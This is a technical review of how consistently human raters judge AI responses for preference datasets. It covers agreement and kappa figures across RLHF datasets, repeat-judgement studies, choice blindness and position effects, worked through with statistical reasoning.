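The largest recent dataset, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), adds no rate to this list. It draws 1.3 million preferences between long answers from three existing collections. One of these infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, counting a later comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Nobody had to compare the two comments directly, so rater agreement isn't defined for that part. The agreement scores the paper does give, 0.65 and 0.55, measure whether people agreed on what counts as a long-form question.

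In the table below, an asterisk marks a kappa worked out from the raw rate, and "weighted" means quadratic-weighted kappa.

| Dataset | Published | Task | Who was compared | Ties | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Raters with raters | Dropped | 72% | 0.44* |
| Same | 2020 | Summaries from one small model | Raters with researchers | Dropped | 77% | 0.54* |
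| Same | 2020 | Summaries from one small model | Researchers with researchers | Dropped | 73% | 0.46* |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Mixed requests | Training raters with one another | – | 72.6% | – |
| Same | 2022 | Mixed requests | Unscreened raters with one another | – | 77.3% | – |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Chat, helpful and harmful | Crowdworkers with researchers | None; weakest preferences dropped | 63% | 0.26* |
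| AlpacaFarm | 2023 | Single instructions | One rater with a majority of three | No tie option | 66% | 0.32* |
| MT-Bench | 2023 | 80 questions, first turn | Experts with experts | Dropped | 81% | 0.62* |
| Same | 2023 | 80 questions, first turn | Experts with experts | Counted | 63% | 0.45* |
| Chatbot Arena | 2024 | Visitors' own prompts | Visitors with experts | – | 73–83% | – |
| Same | 2024 | Visitors' own prompts | Two experts | – | 79%, 90% | – |
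| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Mixed requests, direct comparison | Raters with raters | No tie option | – | 0.489 weighted |
| HelpSteer2 | 2025 | Mixed requests, difference between two scores | Raters with raters | Counted | – | 0.389 weighted |
| MultiPref | 2025 | Mixed requests | Experts and crowdworkers together | Counted | – | 0.268 weighted |
| MultiPref | 2026 | Mixed requests | Two experts | Counted | 49.9% | about 0.2* |
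| HH-RLHF, judged again | 2025 | Chat, helpful and harmful | Students with students | Counted | 59% | 0.40 weighted |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Mixed requests | Raters with raters, after filtering | No tie option | – | 0.89 weighted |

### Why the rows cannot be ranked

HelpSteer3's 0.89 comes from data that its makers had already filtered for agreement, so the gap between it and MultiPref in the table is weak evidence that its raters agreed far better. Such filtering can raise measured agreement substantially. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, kappa between student raters rose from 0.40 to 0.64 when the analysis excluded only the roughly 13% of pairs on which the two raters were at least three steps apart on a five-step scale.

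Ties matter almost as much. MT-Bench's agreement rate is based on 721 comparisons when ties are counted and 479 when they aren't, so at least one person called a tie in about a third of the 721. The two agreement rates imply that both people called a tie in only about 27% of those cases. The raters agreed fairly well on winners but poorly on which pairs were too close to call. Dropping every pair with an abstention would raise the students' agreement rate from 59% to about 72%.

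Many projects also choose raters for their agreement with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues kept applicants who passed a minimum level of agreement, showed raters their disagreements so that they could improve, and fired the lowest performers. *AlpacaFarm* started with 34 people and kept the 16 who agreed with its researchers more than 70% of the time. Anthropic picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them on their choices. Some of the difference between 63% and 77% could therefore come from hiring and training. High agreement after such selection means that raters apply the researchers' standard consistently, which a developer may want, but it is weaker evidence of how much ordinary users would agree.

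Agreement also depends on whom a rater is compared with. The majority vote of three people varies less than one person's judgment, so raters usually agree with it more often. If the raters in *AlpacaFarm* answered independently, 66% agreement with a majority corresponds to between 62% and 66% agreement with a single rater, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Researchers may share an interpretation of the instructions that raters lack.

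Finally, the datasets differ in how much the two responses in a pair tend to differ. MT-Bench compared GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B and other much weaker models, while HH-RLHF's replies mostly came from versions of the same large model. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared numerical representations of the two responses in each pair and found many more near-matches in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-made labels. Raters have less basis for choosing between two nearly identical replies, and that alone would pull agreement towards 50%. Responses with similar wording can still differ in quality, though, since a single wrong digit can ruin an answer.

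### From 63% agreement to 75% accuracy

The earlier formula for repeated answers can turn an agreement rate into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose every pair in HH-RLHF has one correct answer, every rater finds it with the same probability p, and the raters' errors are independent. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

This rearranges to (2p − 1)² = 0.26, which gives a p of about 0.75. On this reading, one label in four is wrong.

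In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, two raters agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%. From this, the organisers estimated that each rater was right 78% of the time, after allowing for a position effect. They stated that they assumed all items were equally difficult.

That assumption is probably false for HH-RLHF, and the accuracy estimate depends on it. Suppose raters always judge 26% of the pairs correctly and guess at random on the other 74%. They would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again gives 63% agreement. They would also be right on the same proportion of pairs, so their average accuracy would be 63% rather than 75%. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give accuracies between these two figures. The 75% is therefore the most favourable estimate, even if all disagreement is random error.

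Nor were the two parties alike. Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, and one number cannot reveal two accuracies. If r and c are the chances that a researcher and a crowdworker are right, the 63% fixes only a product:

(2r − 1) × (2c − 1) = 0.26

If researchers were right 90% of the time, crowdworkers would be right 66% of the time. The 63% agreement rate also has a margin of error of about five points either way, because the sample was 320 pairs. Even under the original assumptions, then, the accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

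Raters can also make the same mistakes, which raises agreement without raising accuracy. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. If a researcher had also missed a broken link that a crowdworker missed, both would have chosen the wrong reply.

The weakest assumption is that each comparison has a single correct answer. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so some of the disagreement may come from raters wanting different things, and fewer than a quarter of the labels may be errors.

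### What predicts disagreement

The most obvious explanation for disagreement between raters is that some comparisons are close. Stiennon and colleagues found it hardest to compare two summaries by the same model, and easiest to compare a model's summary with one written by a person. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion is unlikely to remove settled differences in taste, so much of the original disagreement must have come from missed details or different readings of the task. But some researchers may have given way to their colleagues, so the rise to 95% doesn't show exactly how much of the disagreement was error.

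MT-Bench found a similar pattern, although this result is for agreement between people and GPT-4 acting as a judge. With ties excluded, agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates.

Jha found no such trend in MultiPref. The experts' majority answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 48% of pairs when the two models were close in quality, and on 51% when they were far apart. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with two people per group, the majority answer often depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, which can hide a real trend. The gap in quality between two models is also a poor guide to the gap between two of their responses, because each model's answers vary in quality. Stiennon and colleagues' range is still the better evidence that closeness in quality affects agreement, though it comes only from summaries.

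Agreement also depends on the content of the pair. Zhang and colleagues traced disagreements to causes including unclear prompts, length, format and the handling of refusals. They found that raters favoured different responses, at least one of them with more than a slight preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2.

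These shares depend on how many people judge each pair. If every rater picks the more popular response 80% of the time, two raters disagree on 32% of pairs, but a group of four is not unanimous on 59%. A dataset with more raters per pair will appear more divided even if opinions are equally split. The 39% and 24% figures are useful for deciding how much of a particular dataset needs care, but much less useful for comparing datasets.

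Agreement also varies with the type of task. *HREF* (2024) recruited 16 raters who had passed a test with easy pairs and collected four judgments on each pair in the main study. Agreement between a rater and the others ranged from about 60% to 74% across task categories, so screening on easy pairs evidently doesn't remove disagreement on ordinary ones.

Asking raters for one overall verdict may increase disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on which response was more helpful and 67% of the time on which was safer, but 62% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. Raters choosing between a helpful but risky answer and a safe but useless one must decide how much each quality counts, and they may decide differently. Asking about each quality separately leaves that decision to the developer, who must choose how to combine the two scores.

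Jha tested whether expertise is another source of disagreement. To avoid arbitrary rules for breaking splits within a group, the main analysis kept only the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups still gave different answers on 23.6% of those pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Across all the pairs, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking splits.

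The 9.2% does not prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because interchangeable raters could produce a similar figure. If the four raters on each pair cannot choose a tie and each pick the more popular response 82% of the time, labelling two of them "experts" and two "crowdworkers" will give groups that pick opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group is unanimous. A better test would check whether an expert and a crowdworker agree less often than two experts or two crowdworkers do. Jha's evidence does firmly show that experts often disagree with each other, so hiring experts does not guarantee agreement on a label.

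### The same pairs with two kinds of question

Researchers often prefer pairwise choices to separate ratings because they expect people to answer them more consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part. Each student did two tasks on the same material, at different times and in a different order. In one task, they chose the better response or neither. In the other, they scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the two scores to see which response rated higher.

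| Two students on the same pair | Direct choice | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 59% | 54% |
| Only one of them favours a response | 22% | 32% |
| They favour opposite responses | 19% | 14% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Direct choices produced slightly more matches but also more outright contradictions. After correction for chance, agreement was almost the same for the two methods, so the study doesn't support the idea that pairwise choices are more reliable. The students had only an hour's training and deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", so a project with detailed guidelines might get a different result. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa was higher when raters compared the responses directly (0.489) than when researchers subtracted separate scores (0.389), but the two figures use different scales, so the contrast is only suggestive.

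Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred that difficulty depends more on how researchers set up the task than on the responses themselves. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' ratings were at least three steps apart. Few items were ambiguous under both methods, and the two lists had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. The correlation between disagreement on one task and disagreement on the other was only 0.2.

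There are two reasons to doubt this. A harsh marker and a generous one can be three points apart on both responses and still agree about which is better, so the two lists measure different kinds of disagreement. Random error would also produce little overlap between the lists. With only two students per item, a careless answer can put an ordinary pair on one list and leave it off the other. The researchers would have needed to give some students the same task twice, and see how much those lists overlapped, to separate the effect of the format from random error.

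Despite both objections, a single disagreement between two people is still weak evidence that a pair is ambiguous. It would be safer for a developer to collect a few more answers before discarding the pair.

### What agreement rates leave open

None of the rates in the main table can show why raters disagree. In the earlier examples, wavering raters and firmly divided ones could agree equally often, and collecting more raters per pair does not distinguish them. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters instead of one, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the researchers answer like any other rater, agreement would rise to about 78% when raters make independent random errors on equally hard pairs. It would rise by the same amount if each person had a fixed preference and 83% of people shared the majority's, since a majority of three is more likely than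 a single rater to reflect the popular taste.

Agreement rates also don't show whether raters already had settled preferences or formed them while comparing the outputs, because raters who see the same cues may agree for that reason alone. The rates don't show which raters change criteria between pairs, either.

Some agreement figures help explain why raters disagree when researchers change one thing at a time. The rise to 95% after discussion is evidence against fixed taste as the main cause in that project, and the drop to 62% for an overall verdict suggests that raters weigh helpfulness and safety differently. Such comparisons are scarce because few datasets keep the information they require. Jha tried four collections of human judgements and could use only two. In PRISM, each conversation had a single participant, so no two people judged the same item. HelpSteer2's public release contained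 only average scores, without the raters' identities.

Much less is public about the data behind leading commercial models. Shen and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers stress the importance of good preference data in their technical reports but give little or no detail about it. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the table date from 2020 to 2022, and the companies' models, raters and instructions may have changed since. To find out how often raters agree on a current commercial model's responses, outside researchers have to recruit their own raters, and they won't know whether the developer's raters would behave the same way.

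## Whether the same rater makes the same choice twice

Agreement between raters does not show whether any one of them would give the same answer again. To find out, researchers have to ask raters to judge the same items twice, and few do. Abercrombie and colleagues found in a review that language researchers rarely report self-agreement. In their own exploratory experiments on four language tasks, raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

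The longest record of how consistently raters compare machine-written texts comes from an annual translation competition whose organisers had raters repeat some of their rankings. There is much less evidence on chatbot responses, and it is more recent.

### Repeated rankings of translations

Human judgements decide the official ranking of the translation systems that research teams enter in the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) describes a campaign in which more than 100 people spent 266 hours judging. Each rater saw 10% of the items twice, and another 40% came from a pool that all raters shared, so the organisers could measure self-agreement and inter-rater agreement on the same kind of material.

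Raters did three tasks: ranking up to five translations of a whole sentence, with ties allowed; ranking translations of a short phrase from a sentence; and judging whether the translation of a phrase was acceptable. The paper describes agreement in words, and the table adds the kappa values those words usually stand for.

| Task | Self-agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
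| Ranking whole sentences | Moderate (0.4–0.6) | Fair (0.2–0.4) | 18 seconds |
| Ranking phrases | Substantial (0.6–0.8) | Moderate (0.4–0.6) | 10 seconds |
| Accepting or rejecting phrases | Nearly perfect (above 0.8) | Substantial (0.6–0.8) | 8.5 seconds |

Raters were most likely to repeat their choices when they had the least to weigh up. Callison-Burch and colleagues wondered whether ranking whole sentences was too complex. One translation may read smoothly but get a name wrong, while another is clumsy but accurate, and a rater may weigh these differently the second time. The phrases may also have been easier than average, because the organisers kept only those that software could match up cleanly across all the translations. A chatbot response several paragraphs long is more like the sentences than the phrases.

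Two later papers give exact figures. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the 2010 campaign. *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) reported the 2013 results and recalculated those for 2011 and 2012. Both papers treat each ranking of five translations as ten pairwise comparisons. The kappas below are averages over language pairs.

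| Campaign | Self-agreement | Inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, experts | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 2011 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 2012 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 2013, researchers | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 2013, crowdworkers | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The 2012 row leaves out Spanish to English, where self-agreement was 1.00 only because there was very little data. The 2010 row somewhat overstates agreement because it includes human translations, which the organisers had mixed in with the machine ones to catch careless raters. Raters judged the human version at least as good 96% of the time, and such easy choices are also easy to repeat. Without these comparisons, and with all language pairs pooled, the 2010 figures fall to 0.60 for self-agreement and 0.44 for inter-rater agreement.

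Agreement levels are hard to compare between years, but self-agreement was higher than inter-rater agreement for every language pair in every row. The gap was smallest for German to English in 2012, when self-agreement was 0.392 and inter-rater agreement was 0.385.

### How much of the disagreement is stable

If raters were equally careful and differed only through random error, they would contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. In the 2010 figures, raters contradicted themselves on about 27% of the comparisons they repeated and one another on about 37% of those they shared. These are rough estimates converted from the kappas, which assume that chance alone would produce agreement on a third of comparisons.

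Raters' inconsistency with their own earlier answers could therefore account for most of the disagreement between two raters. By the subtraction described earlier, the other 11 points, a little under 30% of the disagreement, reflect differences between people that last from one showing to the next.

Raters can differ consistently for reasons other than taste. Suppose two raters would rank every set of translations in the same order, but one calls a tie whenever the difference is small, which happens on 30% of pairs, and the other never calls a tie. Even if both repeat their own answers perfectly, they will disagree on 30% of pairs. Bojar and colleagues noted in the 2011 paper that raters' habits vary noticeably.

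Differences in care or skill can also make self-agreement higher than agreement between raters. Suppose half the crowdworkers in 2013 clicked at random, and the other half agreed with themselves and with each other at a kappa of 0.8. Average self-agreement would be 0.4. Only a quarter of pairings would match two careful workers, so average inter-rater agreement would be 0.2. The actual figures, 0.47 and 0.26, are fairly close. The organisers rejected the work of people who failed more than half of at least ten control comparisons, which should have removed many random clickers. They could not tell whether the workers' remaining shortfall relative to researchers came from workers rushing, from researchers' familiarity with the systems, or from something else.

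Memory could also explain some of the gap. If raters recognised a repeated item and copied their first answer 29% of the time, that would produce the whole gap in the 2010 data, even with no lasting differences between raters. That rate seems high for sets of five similar sentences, though it is more plausible if the second showing came soon after the first.

The two rates don't come from the same people. *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees* (Vela and van Genabith, 2015) reports that only 12 of the 38 researchers who judged English-to-German translations in 2013 ranked any sentence more than once, and that those 12 each repeated between 3 and 240 sentences. Someone who ranks hundreds of sentences may be more careful than someone who ranks a handful, in which case the published self-agreement is too high for the group as a whole.

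Vela and van Genabith repeated the task with translation students. In a pilot, the participants all worked through the same 200 items, of which 20 were repeats. Self-agreement was 0.745 and inter-rater agreement 0.494. In the main study, which gave each student a different sample, the figures were 0.772 and 0.510. These are well above the researchers' 0.649 and 0.457 on the same language pair, but the calculation understates chance agreement. With three possible answers, chance agreement can't be lower than one-third, yet the pilot's table lists values as low as 0.095. Using one-third, the lowest possible value, reduces the pilot's self-agreement to 0.70 at most.

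The raw rates from the pilot don't depend on that correction, and they vary widely between raters. Of the 17 participants who repeated anything, three gave identical answers every time, one did so on only 52% of comparisons, and the average was 80%. At least three of the 17 had not finished the task, so a perfect record may be based on very few repeats. The comparisons also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because a rater who moves one translation from first place to last changes four of the ten comparisons in that set.

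Even with these reservations, the translation data are hard to reconcile with the view that all disagreement comes from differences in what people want, because about a quarter of the answers changed when the same person judged the same material again. The data are less helpful for explaining the answers that stayed the same.

### Repeated choices between chatbot responses

The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is much closer to the data developers train on. The researchers took questions that participants had previously asked ChatGPT and had a model answer each twice, once with access to facts about the participant and once without. Ten people returned after three days and could not see their earlier choices. In all 75 comparisons they repeated, they had first preferred one response to the other.

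| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

An overall rate of 68% may sound as though people barely knew what they liked. But if raters have only two options and pick their favourite with probability 0.8, the expected rate is

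0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Raters would produce this result if they favoured one response in each pair by four to one, or if they had settled preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. The overall rate cannot separate these possibilities, and splitting the answers by strength of preference hardly helps. "Much better" answers were repeated more often, as one would expect, but with so few comparisons a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in six even if strength made no difference.

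The intervals in the table treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but only ten people supplied them, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even if the comparisons were independent, the interval for the overall rate would allow a choice probability anywhere from 0.68 to 0.87. Estimating self-agreement to within three percentage points would take about 930 repeated pairs, preferably spread over many more raters. For a developer buying 40,000 comparisons, that would add a little over 2% to the cost.

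The researchers counted a move to "about the same" as a failure to repeat a choice. In the main study, participants chose that middle option in 18% of judgements. If they did so equally often on the repeat, 13 or 14 of the 24 failures would have been moves to a tie, and only 10 or 11 would have been reversals. Among the comparisons where people named a winner both times, they would then have picked the same response about 83% of the time. The 0.8 in the calculation above is therefore probably a low estimate of how reliably these people favour one response.

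Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the rate. For each participant, the researchers started with 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to personal information. Large differences should be easier to judge consistently, but judging whether an answer makes good use of one's personal details is an unusual task, which may make choices less consistent. Participants also judged answers to their own recent questions, and someone who had solved the problem in the meantime may have wanted something different from the answer. The 68% can't be compared with agreement between raters in this study, because no two people judged the same pairs.

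The researchers point out that their reward model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, close to the 73.9% self-agreement on "much better" answers. This doesn't show that the model had almost reached the limit set by human inconsistency, because that limit can be higher than self-agreement. Suppose a rater picks their usual favourite in every pair with probability 0.85. If the rater judges the same pair twice, the two choices match about 74% of the time, because either may be a slip. A perfect model always predicts the favourite, so it scores 85%. Self-agreement equals the limit only if, for every pair, the rater always makes the same choice or is equally likely to choose either answer. Otherwise the limit is higher, and here it could be anywhere between about 74% and 85%, before any allowance for ties.

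### Repeated scores on a 100-point scale

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in two datasets that weren't designed to collect them. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses in their own conversations, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Both use a scale from 0 to 100. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find near-duplicate items that the same person had scored, and counted a difference of 15 points or more between the scores as an inconsistency.

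By that count, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent. The median rater's rate was much higher, at 56%. Both figures can be right if raters with many near-duplicate pairs were far more consistent than those with few. A rate based on only one or two pairs is also very rough.

Scores can also change when preferences don't. A rater who has become more generous, or is using the slider differently, might give two responses 60 and 50 on Monday, then 80 and 70 on Tuesday. The rater would look inconsistent in this analysis but would pick the same response on both days. The 20% therefore doesn't estimate how often raters reverse a choice between two responses.

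For a closer look, the researchers kept the 44 inconsistencies in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They assigned each case to one of the types in their taxonomy:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer on whether one can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
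| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about Kanye West as a role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases were included because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the table doesn't show how often people contradict themselves, or that 57% of preference data consists of non-attitudes. The researchers also report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this follows almost directly from how they define the type.

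In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each rater's ratings of similar prompts. They had 673 observations from 100 raters, but only seven pairs of prompts. In 36% of the observations, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. This overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs the researchers judged that one prompt should get a higher harm rating.

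The three pairs they considered equivalent are a fairer test. In those pairs, 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In the four unequal pairs, raters put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. These results reflect sensitivity to wording at least as much as consistency across repeated ratings, and three pairs are little evidence about either.

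#### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

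Judging the 18.6% requires knowing how many verdicts would flip if the same number of raters were removed at random. Close votes flip easily. For example, if five raters split three to two and two of them are removed at random, the verdict flips 30% of the time.

The correlation could also have more than one source. Random answers average about 50 and can make inconsistent raters look permissive. The top of the scale could have a similar effect, because a person who gives nearly every prompt 95 or 100 has no room to differ by 15 points and so appears both very consistent and very strict. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then favour people who use the top of the scale, whether or not they had thought harder about the prompts.

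The choice of which raters to trust therefore affects safety labels. Filtering improves the labels if the people removed were clicking carelessly, but if they were weighing each prompt on its details while others condemned everything, filtering removed the more discriminating judges. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits. These explained almost nothing, so there is no simple way to screen for it in advance. This is evidence against the earlier objection that the inconsistency is all inattention, which better screening would fix. Against the same objection, they also point to raters who pass attention checks and to the effects of wording and content.

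This evidence suggests that inattention is unlikely to be the full explanation, but it does not show how much inattention explains. A person can pass an attention check and skim the next greeting. Attention also tends to lapse on particular kinds of item, so an effect of content does not rule out inattention. The researchers also think the score of 47 for a reply that only echoed the user looks like a lapse. If lapses come and go within one person, stable traits would not predict them.

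### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness experiments also seem at first to show that raters' choices are unstable. In these experiments, the experimenter secretly switches what a person has chosen and sees whether they notice. In the original study, people picked the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the other face. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

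Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this to AI responses. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify the choice in writing. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. The page omitted the other response and the A or B label. Participants objected in 18 of 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected (95% interval 86–94%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

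One participant chose a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its information as specific and accurate.

That example is striking but not typical. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which response they described, and then checked the results by hand:

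| What the justification described | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the response was not the one chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, as in "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the participants' justifications clearly adopted the substitute. Over a third described the original choice, so these participants apparently remembered what they had liked and either did not read the new page closely or did not think it worth objecting. The rule for counting a detection was also strict, since participants who criticised the displayed response without saying it was the wrong one counted as not having noticed. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is best read as the share of swaps that nobody reported,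 which is larger than the share that nobody noticed.

Wu did not ask participants to choose between the same two responses again, so this figure is not a self-agreement rate. Wu leaves test-retest stability to future work. A rater who firmly prefers accurate answers might choose the Venus response every time and still not object to a misleading page, out of haste or trust in the website. Another might spot every swap by remembering the text, yet choose differently a week later.

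The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference labels. Wu argues that raters who notice a swap but say nothing leave the same corrupted signal as those who miss it, but this is true only when something has altered the choice. In ordinary data collection, the database records the rater's click and nobody switches the responses afterwards.

The experiment is more directly relevant to the written reasons that some projects collect with each choice. If people can give a plausible reason for a choice they did not make, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why they chose as they did. However, unlike Wu's page, many professional interfaces keep both responses in view, which makes a substitution much easier to notice.

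The pairs may have made the swaps hard to notice. Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, below the 63% that Anthropic's researchers had reached and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A rater may not notice a swap if the two responses are about equally good, or if the rater has not read them closely.

Choice blindness could still affect repeat choices. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given false feedback about which face they preferred carried the false preference into later choices, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If people rating AI outputs respond the same way, telling them what they chose before could change what they choose next. A repeat test should therefore hide the earlier answer, as the three-day study did.

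## Position, order and anchoring effects

Reminding raters of an earlier answer could change their next one, and so could other features of the task unrelated to response quality. A position effect occurs when a response wins more often because it is on the left or because the rater reads it last. A sequence effect comes from earlier items in the session, as when a run of poor answers makes an average one look good. Anchoring is a shift towards something the rater has seen, such as a displayed score, a reference answer or an AI system's suggestion. Developers can deal with most position effects by randomising the sides, but that doesn't remove the influence of an AI suggestion, so it helps to measure these effects separately.

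The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported the classic human example of a position effect in 1977. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers hold off from choosing the first things they see. If so, shoppers favored the rightmost pair because they saw it last, not because it was on the right. Position also had as much influence as it could have, because the stockings didn't differ in quality.

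### Swap tests and side counts

A swap test, which repeats a pair with the sides reversed, measures position effects and ordinary inconsistency together. If a rater picks A over B 70% of the time regardless of position, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85, the same response wins both times on only 58% of pairs. This is the same rate as in the earlier repeat test, even though position has no effect.

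Now suppose that the gap rises by 0.5 when A is on the left and falls by 0.5 when A is on the right.

| | No position effect | Left side favoured by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A when A is on the left | 70% | 79% |
| Picks A when A is on the right | 70% | 59% |
| Picks A on average, with sides randomised | 70% | 69% |
| Same response wins in both orders | 58% | 55% |
| Picks the left side both times | 21% | 33% |
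| Picks the right side both times | 21% | 12% |
| Left side's share of all wins | 50% | 60% |

Changing the layout moves this rater's choices by about 20 points but lowers the swap test result by only three, from 58% to 55%. The effect is much clearer in the left side's share of wins. If a coin toss decides which response goes on the left and position has no effect, that side should win half the time, but here it wins 60%. A researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with about 180 independent comparisons. Detecting the fall in the swap test result would take about 2,200 swapped pairs, even if the researcher knew the 58% in advance.

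A swap test is more useful if the researcher also counts which side the inconsistent choices favour. Let p be the chance of picking A when it is on the left and q the chance when it is on the right. The rater picks the left side twice with probability p(1 − q) and the right side twice with probability (1 − p)q. Dividing one by the other gives

[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] = exp((0.85 + 0.5) − (0.85 − 0.5)) = exp(1) ≈ 2.7

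The gap of 0.85 cancels, so the ratio depends only on the position effect, not on how strongly the rater prefers A. If there is no position effect, the ratio is 1. This method would need about 80 swapped pairs to have the same 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Raters' opposite side biases can cancel out in both counts. If half the raters favour the left by 0.5 and half favour the right by the same amount, each side wins 50% overall. Researchers therefore need to count how often each side wins for each rater as well as for the group.

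Randomising the sides keeps position from favouring A or B on average. If A always appeared on the left, it would win 79% of the time instead of 70%, and two equally good responses would split 62 to 38. With random sides, equally good responses split 50–50 and A wins 69% of the time. A stronger position effect would shrink A's lead even with random sides. If half the raters clicked on the left without reading, A would win 60% of the time.

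This protection applies to averages. In a dataset with one answer per pair, each label comes from a single layout, and in the example B wins 41% of the time when A is on the right but 21% when A is on the left. The position effect therefore makes each label noisier, even though the noise favours neither response on average.

### Position effects with AI responses

Only a few researchers have measured position effects in people who compare AI responses. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had workers in India judge answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. The researchers repeated about 1,970 pairs, 10% of the total, with the order of the responses swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and the researchers concluded that position bias was very low.

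Each verdict was the majority vote of three workers, so the 90% measures how consistent the majorities were, not how often individual workers agreed with themselves. If votes are independent, nobody calls a tie and all pairs are equally hard, 90% consistency in the majority corresponds to individual votes matching across the two layouts 76% of the time. If every pair is instead either certain or a coin toss, individual votes match 90% of the time.

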